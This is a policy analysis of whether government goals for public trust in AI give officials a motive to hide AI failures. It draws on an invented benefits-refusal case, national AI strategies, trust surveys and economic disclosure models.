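# Public Trust as a Policy Goal and the Disclosure of AI Failures

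## What counts as disclosing an AI failure, and what trust means here

Several governments, including Canada's, have made it a policy goal for more of their citizens to trust artificial intelligence (AI), mainly because they expect people who trust AI to use it. When an AI system fails, regulators, customers and the people harmed often find out only if the organisation that built or ran the system tells them. The policy goal may conflict with disclosure, because an official whose job is to raise public confidence may have a motive to keep failures quiet. The official might instead decide that nobody will trust a government that hides its errors, and set up a system for reporting them.

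In an invented case, a ministry uses an AI system to sort claims for housing benefit. The cabinet has given the ministry a trust goal, meaning a stated policy aim of raising public trust or confidence in AI, with or without a numerical target. The cabinet judges progress by a trust metric, which is a survey score or index. Here the metric is the share of adults who say they are confident in how government uses AI, and a polling firm measures it each autumn. In May an auditor inside the ministry finds that the system wrongly refused 1,200 claims over the winter because it treated irregular earnings as undeclared income. Some families have fallen behind on their rent, and nobody outside the ministry knows the cause.

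Real welfare systems have had comparable problems. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) mention a Dutch system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to find vulnerable children. Both drew wide criticism, and the authorities stopped using them.

### What the ministry could disclose, and to whom

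Disclosure means telling someone outside the organisation about a failure. The ministry could do this in an incident report. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though laws differ on which incidents are reportable. If a caseworker had caught the refusals before the letters went out, the failure would have been a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not.

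A recall goes further. It means correcting a product already in use, or removing it from the market, because of a defect. The supplier would have to repair or withdraw the system at every agency that bought it, and the ministry would have to reopen 1,200 files. There may also be an unfavourable evaluation result, which is a test finding that a system performs worse or less safely than its owner wants or a rule requires. The ministry would have such a result if it tested the next version of the software in June and found the same error at half the rate.

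For each of these the audience may be a regulator, in confidence, or the public.

| | To a regulator in confidence | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The regulator learns of the refusals; the survey score stays put unless someone leaks the report | Claimants learn why they lost the money; newspapers carry the story before the autumn survey |
| Recall | Secrecy cannot last, because other agencies have to act | Every agency using the product hears of the defect, and so do its claimants |
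| Unfavourable evaluation result | The regulator can ask for changes before the new version goes live | The ministry takes criticism for a harm that has not yet happened |

The trust goal would probably most affect disclosure of the evaluation result, because no outsider knows that the test took place, nobody has yet suffered from the new version, and a summary can be worded gently. The ministry would find it harder to stay silent about the recall, but it could delay the announcement until the pollsters have finished. A confidential incident report threatens the trust score least, so the goal might not affect it, at least while officials believe that the regulator will keep it confidential.

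### Trust, trustworthiness and use

Laux and colleagues define trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party under risk and uncertainty about that party's intentions. They distinguish trust in people, institutions and technology. A claimant may trust the software to read a payslip but doubt that the ministry would admit a mistake, or the other way round. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) likewise treat trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators as separate and not interchangeable. They cite research on content moderation in which people who distrusted humans trusted AI more. A rising score for trust in AI could therefore reflect falling trust in the ministry.

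Some philosophers doubt that people can trust a product rather than merely rely on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust involves a commitment. Someone who forgets to bring lunch lets a friend down if they had promised to bring it, but not if they were only in the habit of bringing it. On this view, the claimant only relies on the software, because software doesn't make commitments. The ministry did commit to paying what the law allows. The wrong refusals broke that commitment, and concealing them would be a second breach.

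Trustworthiness is how far a system or institution deserves trust, whatever people think of it. The benefits system was equally untrustworthy in April, when nobody knew about the error, and in May, when one auditor did.

Finally, adoption means use. An adoption target is a numerical goal for the share of people, firms or public bodies that use AI, and a government can meet one without winning any trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observed that when people have no choice, their actions are equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. Someone who needs housing benefit, for example, has no choice. The limited empirical evidence also gives little reason to infer one of these quantities from another. Laux and colleagues report a survey of Chinese citizens who had just used an AI voice robot for tax questions, which found no significant relationship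 between using it and trusting the government. In an American survey that they also review, people's trust in particular organisations to manage AI responsibly did not predict whether they supported developing it.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) note that earlier game-theoretic models of AI governance treated a user's decision to adopt a system as if it were trust. They instead define trust as checking less often, where each check has a cost to the user. In their model, a developer earns *b* whenever a user adopts its product, pays *c* to make the product safe, and pays a penalty *v* if it sells an unsafe one. If the user always adopts and never checks, a safe product earns the developer *b − c* per round and an unsafe one earns *b − v*, so the unsafe product is more profitable whenever the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. If the user checks every round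 and leaves after one bad experience, the unsafe developer earns *b − v* only once, an average of (*b − v*)/*r* per round over *r* rounds.

With illustrative values of *b* = 10, *c* = 3 and *v* = 1 over ten rounds, the safe product earns 7 per round from either user. The unsafe product earns 9 per round from the user who never checks and 0.9 from the one who does.

The model settles into one of three long-run states: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that nearly everybody adopts, and safe AI that nearly everybody adopts. Either of the last two would meet an adoption target. Bashir and colleagues find that the safe state requires penalties larger than the cost of safety and users who can still check the AI occasionally. A benefits claimant cannot inspect the software, so a published failure report is one of the few practical ways to check it.

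### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk to an audience at the UK Parliament, O'Neill called the aim of having more trust "stupid". Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. The proper aim is for people to place and refuse trust intelligently, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Polls are a bad guide because they leave out the matter at hand. Most people asked whether they trust schoolteachers would sensibly want to know what they would be trusting them to do.

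AI researchers call a similar ideal calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with actual trustworthiness. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) stresses that both trust and trustworthiness change over time. In the ministry's case, trust in the benefits system ought to fall once the auditor has found the error, at least until someone repairs it. A ministry that wants calibrated trust would count that fall as success, but one that answers for the confidence score would count it as failure, and the easiest way to avoid it is to say nothing. In the abstract for *Worthy of Trust?* (2025), a panel at an ECPR political science conference, Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti call the likely result "manufactured trust", which is confidence that officials have raised without regard to how well the systems work.

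In a 2009 lecture on auditing, O'Neill gave part of the reason a government might choose the cruder goal. Attitudes are easy to survey, whereas trustworthiness is hard to observe because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. *What makes a Good Auditor?* therefore argues that an audit is worth having only if it can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. In the sock shop example from the parliamentary talk, a shop that takes back socks without questions makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a good reason to trust it. Voluntary disclosure of a failure seems to provide the same kind of evidence, and seems harder to fake than a publicity campaign.

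O'Neill is less consistent about what the polls show. In her 2009 lecture, she says public trust declined while accountability grew, but in her parliamentary talk she finds little evidence of a decline. Her argument for well-placed trust does not depend on whether trust has declined.

European Union policy shows how a government can blur these distinctions in law. In a 2020 White Paper the European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the uptake of AI, and in 2021 it proposed the AI Act as a framework for "trustworthy AI". Laux and colleagues argue that the proposal conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. It required an assessment, before a high-risk system went on sale, that the system met the rules and that its remaining risks were acceptable. In many cases the developer could make this assessment itself, so experts with a product to sell would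 decide what citizens ought to trust. Laux and colleagues also object that a single assessment before sale cannot establish trustworthiness, because institutions have to keep demonstrating it through controls, communication and accountability.

That objection matters for disclosure. If a system counts as trustworthy from the day of sale, a later failure embarrasses whoever approved it, whereas an owner who has to keep showing that it deserves trust does so partly by reporting failures.

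The criticism concerns the 2021 proposal. According to *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, Article 1 of the final Act promotes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but the text sets no explicit goal for human trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* interprets the Act more favourably. People cannot inspect high-risk systems themselves, so the Act gives them proxies such as the CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to EU rules. Regulators are responsible for keeping these proxies accurate. This is a fair defence, but it works only if regulators learn when a marked system fails.

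### The hypothesis and its rival

The worry about trust goals comes down to a chain of five links, and any of them can fail.

1. A government sets a trust goal. Many policy documents praise trust in passing, and a phrase that nobody tracks gives nobody a motive.
2. A particular body answers for the goal. If it belongs to the government at large, no official's budget or career depends on the score.
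3. That body can influence disclosure. The ministry in the example runs the system and writes the report. Where an independent auditor decides what to publish, the ministry's wishes may not matter.
4. The body expects disclosure to hurt the goal. It need not be right. Laux and colleagues recall that the UK began sending Parliament detailed annual reports on animal experiments in order to seem more trustworthy, and apparently only deepened mistrust of scientists. Officials who remember such episodes may expect the worst, although, as Laux and colleagues warn, it does not follow that secrecy would have produced trust.
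5. No stronger duty or risk of exposure offsets the motive. Exposure is the discovery by outsiders of a failure that its owner did not disclose. A legal duty with real penalties can outweigh a survey score, and so can a journalist who is already asking questions. A safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties or liability for those who report promptly and in good faith, lowers the price of honesty instead.

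Where all five links hold, we can expect underreporting, the gap between the failures an organisation should have reported and those it did. If each link held in 70% of cases, independently of the rest, all five would hold together in only about 17%. However, the links are unlikely to be independent, since a cabinet that cares enough to set a target will usually make someone answer for it.

Disclosure may be less likely to hurt the score than it seems, depending on the metric. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 24 countries to the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and found that the strongest predictor was general optimism about science and technology. Their data cannot show what would change anyone's mind. Still, a score based on such a broad question might barely change if the 1,200 housing claims were disclosed, and a ministry that knew this would have little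 to gain by hiding them.

The rival hypothesis is that a trust goal makes governments build reporting systems they would otherwise lack. Andargoli, Gholipour Fereidouni and Tajaddini (2026), in *Is trust the missing lever in Australia's AI policy?*, argue that trust should be a core objective of Australian policy. To achieve it, they propose mandatory transparency for high-risk systems, independent oversight or audit in healthcare, finance and public services, and public awareness campaigns. They cite a study of 40 countries in which a one-unit rise in negative attitudes to science and technology went with about 15% less AI start-up activity. This evidence that trust matters is only suggestive, because it is a correlation and concerns science in general. But the policy argument does not rest on it alone, since a minister who has promised public confidence needs something to show for the promise,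 such as an audit regime.

Which hypothesis fits may depend on how a government measures trust. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes public trust among its criteria and gives its top mark for trust-building measures only to countries with independent audits, certification schemes and means of redress. An official who pursued that mark would be creating ways for failures to come to light. *Regulation and Trust* (2026), which introduces a journal issue on the subject, similarly finds that regulation and trust often complement or reinforce each other.

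However, *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian federal government's public register of AI systems, warns that a register may appear to steady trust but erode it over time if people have no way to contest what they find there. Both hypotheses could be true of the same ministry. It might open a public incident register to win citizens' confidence, then two years later, a month before the survey, record 1,200 wrong refusals there as "processing delays".

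## How national AI strategies make trust and adoption into goals

Few real governments have gone as far as the one in the invented benefits case, which judges its ministry by a survey score. National AI strategies often describe trust as valuable, and several contain adoption targets, but numerical targets for trust are hard to find. Some strategies could therefore give officials more reason than others to keep a failure quiet.

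### Canada

Canada puts trust closer to the centre of its policy than most countries do. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust the "north star" of the country's plan, named AI for All. It argues that Canadians will benefit economically from AI only if they learn to use it, and that they will use it only if they trust it. At the launch in June, Mark Carney said the government would build trust so that all Canadians could use AI "safely and with confidence", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

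A global survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. Canadians are also almost evenly split on whether AI is good for society (34%) or harmful (36%), and half see it as a threat to humanity. The Canadian government concludes that low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints" on wider use.

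Canada aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The starting figure is Statistics Canada's estimate of the share that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. To reach 60% on time, the share would have to grow by more than five percentage points a year, about twice the increase that businesses were planning for the following year. The definition of adoption may also loosen. In another passage, the target is for 60% of businesses to "have adopted AI tools", which sounds easier to meet than using AI to produce goods or services. Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized enterprises have already experimented with generative AI, so the choice of definition could decide whether Canada hits the target.

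The strategy's own figures give some reason to doubt that distrust is what keeps businesses from using AI. Among firms that do not use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The government calls this a "translation problem" and rules out resistance as the cause. If that is right, loans and better products for particular industries would do more to meet the 60% target than a public record free of failures, and an official worried about the target would gain little by hiding a failure. The strategy offers such help, including a $500 million financing programme for SMEs. But an official who remembers only its main message, that trust makes adoption possible, could easily conclude that hiding a failure would help meet the target.

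The strategy has no comparable figure for trust. Its list of intended outcomes has figures for students reached, jobs created, economic growth and adoption, but it does not include a higher rank in the KPMG–Melbourne survey or a better score in any other. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, signed the foreword, and the government will use a Statistics Canada programme to track AI's effects on society, work and the economy, but no particular body is responsible for achieving a given level of trust. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called the document "light on timelines and details", which is especially true of its plans for trust.

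The plans for dealing with failures are similarly thin. One passage lists monitoring and reporting AI incidents among the signals of safety that help people choose systems, but none of the actions that follow creates a reporting scheme. The government will spend $50 million on the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, do research and evaluate AI models transparently. It will also set up a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, fund work on standards and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

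The evaluations and the certification programme could reveal defects, so they partly support the rival hypothesis that a trust goal leads governments to build ways of checking. However, the strategy would not require a company to tell anyone if its certified product wrongly refused someone a loan. The government's promised privacy and online safety laws might add such a requirement, but the strategy does not mention one.

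The government also plans to be an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies and to take equity in some of the most promising ones through a $500 million fund. A serious failure at one of them could then embarrass the government as a buyer and cost it money as a shareholder, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about the failure even if nobody surveyed the public's trust in AI.

### The United States, Scotland and the United Kingdom

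In the United States, public trust is a goal for the government's own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-21, told federal agencies to speed up their use of AI and named public trust as one of three priorities. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. The memorandum contains no survey, score or target for trust. Its section on trust consists almost entirely of safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them for harm and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal. An agency must stop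 using a system that does not meet these requirements unless the agency's Chief AI Officer, whose job includes promoting AI, grants a waiver.

The invented benefits system would fall under these rules, because M-25-21 presumes that AI used to decide who gets benefits is high-impact. An American auditor who found 1,200 wrong refusals could therefore insist that the agency fix the problem or switch the system off. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and a summary of each waiver, but the memorandum does not require them to report incidents such as these refusals to OMB or the public.

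Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the required information for 90 high-impact uses and had retired or pulled back four others. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that neither answered nor posted an updated inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records system from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the requirements no longer applied to those systems.

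The new labels may have been correct, because an office assistant will seldom be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agencies were responding to a deadline with a consequence attached, and the phrase "public trust" alone would probably not have made them revisit their labels. The published inventories also helped check agencies' statements. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory recorded that nobody had yet completed the independent review.

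Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the Trump administration had carried over many of these safeguards from the Biden administration's earlier memorandum. They should therefore not be credited to the trust goal.

*Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* sets a goal of "widespread literacy, trust and confidence in engaging with AI" by 2031, but gives no figure for "widespread". The Scottish Government plans to complete ten actions by the end of March 2027, including a national programme to speed up adoption by SMEs and a series of public engagements to "ensure public trust and confidence". AI Scotland, which the government leads with business and technology partners, is responsible for both. An advisory board that will include business leaders and AI champions from industry will evaluate AI Scotland's work.

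The business minister, Richard Lochhead (2026), told a parliamentary committee in a March letter that the government would publish an evaluation at the end of each of the strategy's three phases. This gives officials deadlines, but evaluators will have to judge their progress against goals stated only in words.

The Scottish Government's outcome on "trusted use" of AI in public services is better designed than its title suggests, because it describes services that are "transparent, fair and accountable". These are features of the service, so they concern trustworthiness, and a public body could achieve them by reporting its failures openly even if confidence fell as a result. Public bodies must also use the Scottish AI Register, where people can look up which AI systems each body runs. But the plan's measures for users, adoption and regulation include no duty to report failures. The government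 has promised a report by 2027 on whether Scotland needs its own AI rules.

The UK Government's headline goal is for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. A minister sets out this ambition at the start of the *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), and adds that people will adopt AI widely only if they are confident that it is safe. *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, traces the ambition to a lecture the Chancellor gave in March. The government has since committed more than £200 million to it, according to the press release *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

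"Fastest" could refer to the growth of adoption or to its level. Either way, Britain's rank depends partly on what other countries do. Canada, also in the G7, wants to multiply its own business adoption by five, so Britain could fall behind even if its adoption rises. Britain could also come first because adoption stalls in the other countries.

### Australia, Japan, South Korea and the European Union

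Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 makes keeping Australians safe one of its three goals, but sets no numerical target for trust. The government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. Andargoli and colleagues want trust to become a core objective of Australian policy, but the plan does not make it one.

Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in the same month, uses the language of trustworthy AI and sets a target for the share of the public using AI, initially 50% and later 80%.

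South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is formally titled as a law on developing AI and establishing a foundation for trust. The Act sets no trust score, but it requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. This gives a regulator at least limited information about failures.

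The EU has the firmest numerical target. In a 2022 decision on its "Digital Decade", it set the goal that at least 75% of enterprises should use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, so a company that uses cloud computing but no AI would count. Member states have to submit plans for reaching the EU's digital targets and the European Commission reports on progress, but no country is fined for falling short.

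| | Wording of the goal | Number and date | How measured | Who answers for it | Reporting of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Trust as the "north star"; wider use by business | Trust: none. Adoption: 60% of businesses by 2034 | Adoption: Statistics Canada's figures on business use | No body named for trust | Mentioned as a signal of safety; no scheme |
| Scotland | Widespread literacy, trust and confidence by 2031 | None | Evaluation after each phase | AI Scotland, which an advisory board evaluates | No duty in the measures for users, adoption or regulation |
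| United States | Public trust in federal use of AI | No trust score; safeguards due by 3 April 2026 | Inventories and compliance plans | Agency heads and Chief AI Officers | Agencies publish waivers; no new duty to report incidents |
| United Kingdom | Fastest adopter in the G7, on condition that people are confident AI is safe | First place | Comparison with other G7 countries | Ministers | Not part of the ambition |
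| Australia | Keeping people safe, as one of three goals | None for trust | No trust score | Industry department | Mainly existing laws |
| Japan | Trustworthy AI and wide use | 50% of the public, later 80% | Share of people who use AI | AI headquarters in the cabinet | The government can investigate harms; no general duty to report |
| South Korea | A "foundation for trust" | None in the Act | No trust score in the Act | Science ministry | Developers of the largest models report on their risk management |
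| European Union | Use of cloud computing, big data or AI | 75% of enterprises by 2030 | Business surveys | Commission and member states | Separate duty in the AI Act to report serious incidents |

### Which goals can put pressure on an official

Most statements about trust in these documents are rhetorical aims, which no measurement could show to have failed. Canada's north star, the American priority and the Korean title are all examples. A tracked survey score goes further, because the government commits itself to watching a particular result and someone has to explain any fall in the score. None of the eight quite does this for trust. Canada quotes its rank without promising to improve it, and the UK regularly surveys public attitudes, but its ministers have staked their reputation on adoption. A binding number adds a threshold and a date. The Canadian, Japanese and European adoption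 targets are in this category, although only the European one is in a legal act. The others bind their governments only in that opponents and journalists can quote them later.

A rhetorical aim puts no direct pressure on a decision about disclosure, because it gives officials no number to miss. A survey score can create that pressure every time pollsters publish a new one. With a binding target, the pressure probably also depends on how close the government is to meeting it. If adoption stands at 59% a few months before the deadline for a 60% target, one bad headline might matter a good deal. If it stands at 35%, the government will miss the target anyway, so a further disclosure makes little difference.

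Even so, an adoption target discourages disclosure less directly than a trust score would. News of a failure reduces adoption only if it lowers trust and the lower trust puts off people or firms that would otherwise have used AI. The Canadian figures suggest that lower trust often has little effect on whether businesses adopt AI. A machine shop that sees no use for AI will not change its plans because a housing ministry made mistakes. The effect might be larger if the failure occurred in a product that thousands of small firms were about to buy, and the agency promoting that product would then have the strongest reason to delay disclosure.

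The distant deadline also weakens the pressure to meet the Canadian target, which falls due in 2034, after at least one more federal election. The strategy sets no interim milestones, and the ministers who announced it will probably have left their posts by the deadline. Annual figures from Statistics Canada could still cause them some discomfort, particularly if Britain or Germany pulls ahead.

Rhetorical aims can indirectly influence what governments do, mainly what they choose to publicise. Before Scotland's strategy appeared, the parliamentary committee to which Lochhead was replying had asked for "case studies of proven successes", along with training to build senior leaders' confidence in adopting AI. The published strategy contains several such case studies, including one on a tool that helps Citizens Advice Scotland find its most urgent cases. Canada's strategy describes a tool that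 warns staff at a Toronto hospital when patients are about to deteriorate, and unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital started using it. Readers of these documents learn a lot about systems that work and almost nothing about particular systems that went wrong. A phrase about confidence was enough to encourage this imbalance, without anyone having to conceal anything.

### What the trust surveys ask

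If a government did track trust as a score, it would probably use an existing survey. For the 2025 study that placed Canada 42nd, researchers asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI systems and, separately, how capable and how safe they thought the systems were. The polling company Ipsos asks in its international surveys whether products that use AI make people excited or nervous. It also surveys British adults, and its *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) breaks the answers down by age, education and employment.

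The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs its own tracker of public attitudes to data and AI. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports the fourth wave. DSIT has also started a broader survey of public engagement, but it published the first results in July (DSIT, 2026), so they cannot yet show a trend.

All of these surveys record what people think about AI, which is useful to a government that wants to know which groups feel anxious or left out. But respondents have no special knowledge of how often the systems fail, as the country rankings show. People in Canada and in most of the countries ranked above it use many of the same chatbots, made by the same few companies, so differences in software safety can hardly explain the differences in trust. In the KPMG–Melbourne study, people in emerging economies generally expressed more trust than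 people in rich ones, which may have to do with how much they expect to gain from the technology.

A rank has a further drawback as a target. Canada could move up from 42nd place because trust fell faster elsewhere.

A trust score can also rise simply because more people use AI, even if the systems are no safer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* describes polling by Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, in which trust and optimism were closely associated with regular use. Suppose 70% of regular users trust AI and 30% of other people do. If regular users make up 40% of the population, the overall score is 46%. If their share grows to 60%, and the new users come to trust AI at the same rate as existing users, the score rises to 54%.

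We cannot tell from the polling whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use, and the difference matters for policy. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, treats trust as a means to faster adoption, as does the Canadian government. The Oxford Internet Institute describes proposals that include public education, a broadcast lecture series and open days at AI laboratories. These might help people judge AI better and might raise trust scores, but they would not fix a faulty system.

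Some evidence also suggests that trust does not have to come before adoption. In the 17 countries that the KPMG–Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, people trusted AI less by the time of the later study, although many more of them used it. Trust may still matter, since adoption might have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more. But the finding suggests that a government can meet an adoption target while trust declines. If so, the target gives officials less reason to protect AI's reputation than they may suppose.

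The most serious weakness of a trust score for disclosure is that it cannot distinguish a year without failures from a year in which nobody reported any. In the foreword to an earlier wave of its tracker, DSIT wrote of the need to build "justified trust". DSIT was right to specify that trust should be justified, but a survey of attitudes can measure only how much people trust AI, not whether they have good reason to.

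A government would need evidence about AI systems themselves to find out whether trust in them is justified. Scotland's strategy includes a case study of one way to collect it, a framework developed by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Developers using the framework document an AI system's risks and measure its trustworthiness throughout development. Organisations have already applied it in medical technology, autonomous systems and manufacturing. However, the Scottish Government has not adopted the framework's measures to test whether the strategy has met its own aims for trust.

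## When hiding a failure pays: a simple model

A trust score cannot reveal failures that nobody reports, but the people who answer the survey could take silence as a sign of bad news. If they did, an official would gain nothing by keeping quiet. Economists have worked out when people should draw this inference, and in the basic case it gives officials a reason to be honest.

### Why silence should give a failure away

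Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does and earns a commission that rises with the amount sold. He may withhold any fact but cannot state a false one, because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer understands his motives and responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact he withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything, a result economists call unravelling. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

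Suppose ten agencies run benefits software with error rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and everyone knows that each agency has measured its own rate. If all ten stay silent, the public can only assume that each has the average rate, 5.5%. The five agencies with rates of 5% or less would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the other five is 8%, so the agencies at 6% and 7% publish too. The agency at 8% then publishes because the average among the remaining three is 9%, and the agency at 9% publishes because the average among the last two is 9.5%. Only the agency at 10% stays silent, and everyone can work out its rate.

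Milgrom's proof is more direct. The salesman could always report the truth, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product. The buyer therefore never underestimates the product. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is also right on average, and so can't overestimate the product either.

Under these conditions a trust goal would do no harm. The ministry in the benefits case would still publish the 1,200 wrong refusals, however much it cared about its confidence score, because staying silent would lower that score by at least as many points as publishing.

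### Why officials can still stay silent

The argument works only if the audience can tell when someone is holding something back. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside the ministry can verify that. The public did not know that an auditor was examining the benefits system in May, so it has no reason to be suspicious when no audit report appears.

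In the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, a sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. Senders with bad evidence can therefore hide among those who have nothing to report.

In the example of the ten agencies, suppose each has only a 50% chance of having measured its error rate, and outsiders cannot tell which ones have. Agencies that know their rate is 6% or less still publish it, but those that know it is 7% or more do not, because the public now estimates a silent agency's rate at about 6.4%. If 90% of agencies had measured their rates, only the agencies at 9% and 10% would hide theirs.

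It would therefore help to announce each test before anyone knows the result. The American inventories already do part of this by recording whether an agency has completed its independent review. However, Dye's model assumes that ignorance is a matter of luck. An agency that can choose whether to test its software, but would have to publish the result, may prefer not to test it.

Economists have identified other obstacles to unravelling. When disclosure is costly, senders withhold news that falls below some threshold, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) adds that the audience may be naive and underestimate how often silence means bad news. People answering a general survey about AI are probably naive in this way, since few will have noticed that a particular ministry does not publish its error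 rates.

Some complications favour disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news systematically. But in the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), senders whose evidence carries a date release bad news only once it is too old to lower the audience's opinion of how things stand now. The ministry could do the same by publishing the May audit only after replacing the software, which would be too late for the families in arrears.

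### One ministry's decision

These theories do not include a trust goal, but a simple formula can add one. The formula below is an illustration for the benefits case. It does not come from the literature, and its numbers are invented.

- *w* is the weight the ministry puts on each point of its trust score.
- *d* is the number of points it loses by disclosing the failure.
- *L* is the larger number of points it loses if it hides the failure and outsiders expose it.
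- *p* is the chance of exposure.
- *F* is the fine, or any other penalty, that follows exposure.
- *S* is the benefit of disclosing, mainly what the ministry and other agencies learn from the report.

Disclosure costs the ministry *wd* and brings it *S*. Hiding the failure costs it *p*(*wL* + *F*) on average. The ministry therefore discloses when

*wd* ≤ *p*(*wL* + *F*) + *S*

or, with the trust terms together on the left,

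*w*(*d* − *pL*) ≤ *pF* + *S*.

Increasing *w*, the weight on trust, makes hiding more attractive if *p* is below *d*/*L*, because the ministry then expects to lose more points by disclosing (*d*) than by hiding (*pL*). If *p* is above *d*/*L*, increasing *w* makes disclosure more attractive.

Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 4 points and exposure lowers it by 10, while the fine is worth 20 and the benefit of learning 1. The turning point is then a 40% chance of exposure. At 10%, the condition becomes 3*w* ≤ 3, so the ministry stops disclosing once *w* exceeds 1. At 50%, it becomes −*w* ≤ 11, which is true for any weight.

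| Chance of exposure | Highest *w* at which the ministry discloses | The same, if half of exposures come after the score is final |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | No limit | 4.5 |
| 50% | No limit | 7.3 |
| 80% | No limit | No limit |

The last column accounts for exposures that come too late to affect the score, such as a newspaper story in December when pollsters recorded the score in October. If half of all exposures are late, a 50% chance of exposure reduces the expected score only as much as a 25% chance would, although the ministry still pays the fine for every exposure. The condition becomes 1.5*w* ≤ 11, so a heavy enough trust goal again favours hiding. The turning point rises from a 40% to an 80% chance of exposure.

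In these examples the trust goal never makes a ministry disclose an error it would otherwise hide, because a ministry with no concern for its score (*w* = 0) would disclose anyway. This changes if disclosure has other costs. Suppose reopening the 1,200 files and repaying the claimants costs the ministry 13 more, on average, if it discloses than if it hides. If there is a 50% chance of exposure, always in time to affect the score, the condition for disclosure becomes −*w* ≤ −2. A ministry that is indifferent to its score now hides the error, while one with a weight of 2 or more discloses it. A trust goal can therefore increase disclosure, as the rival hypothesis predicts, if exposure is likely and comes soon enough.

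The result also depends on how the public reacts. If exposure reduces trust no more than a voluntary admission, *d* equals *L*, and putting more weight on trust favours hiding unless exposure is certain. If an admission doesn't reduce trust at all, putting more weight on trust never favours hiding. Only evidence can settle how large these losses are. Both would be smaller if trust were measured by a survey question whose answers barely change after particular failures. If an admission lost 0.4 points instead of 4, and exposure lost 1 point instead of 10, a ministry facing a 10% chance of exposure would disclose at any weight up to 10.

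The formula also assumes that the public does not penalise silence. If people were suspicious enough to take 2 points off a silent ministry whose failure never came out, the highest weight at which the ministry would still disclose, given a 10% chance of exposure, would rise from 1 to 2.5.

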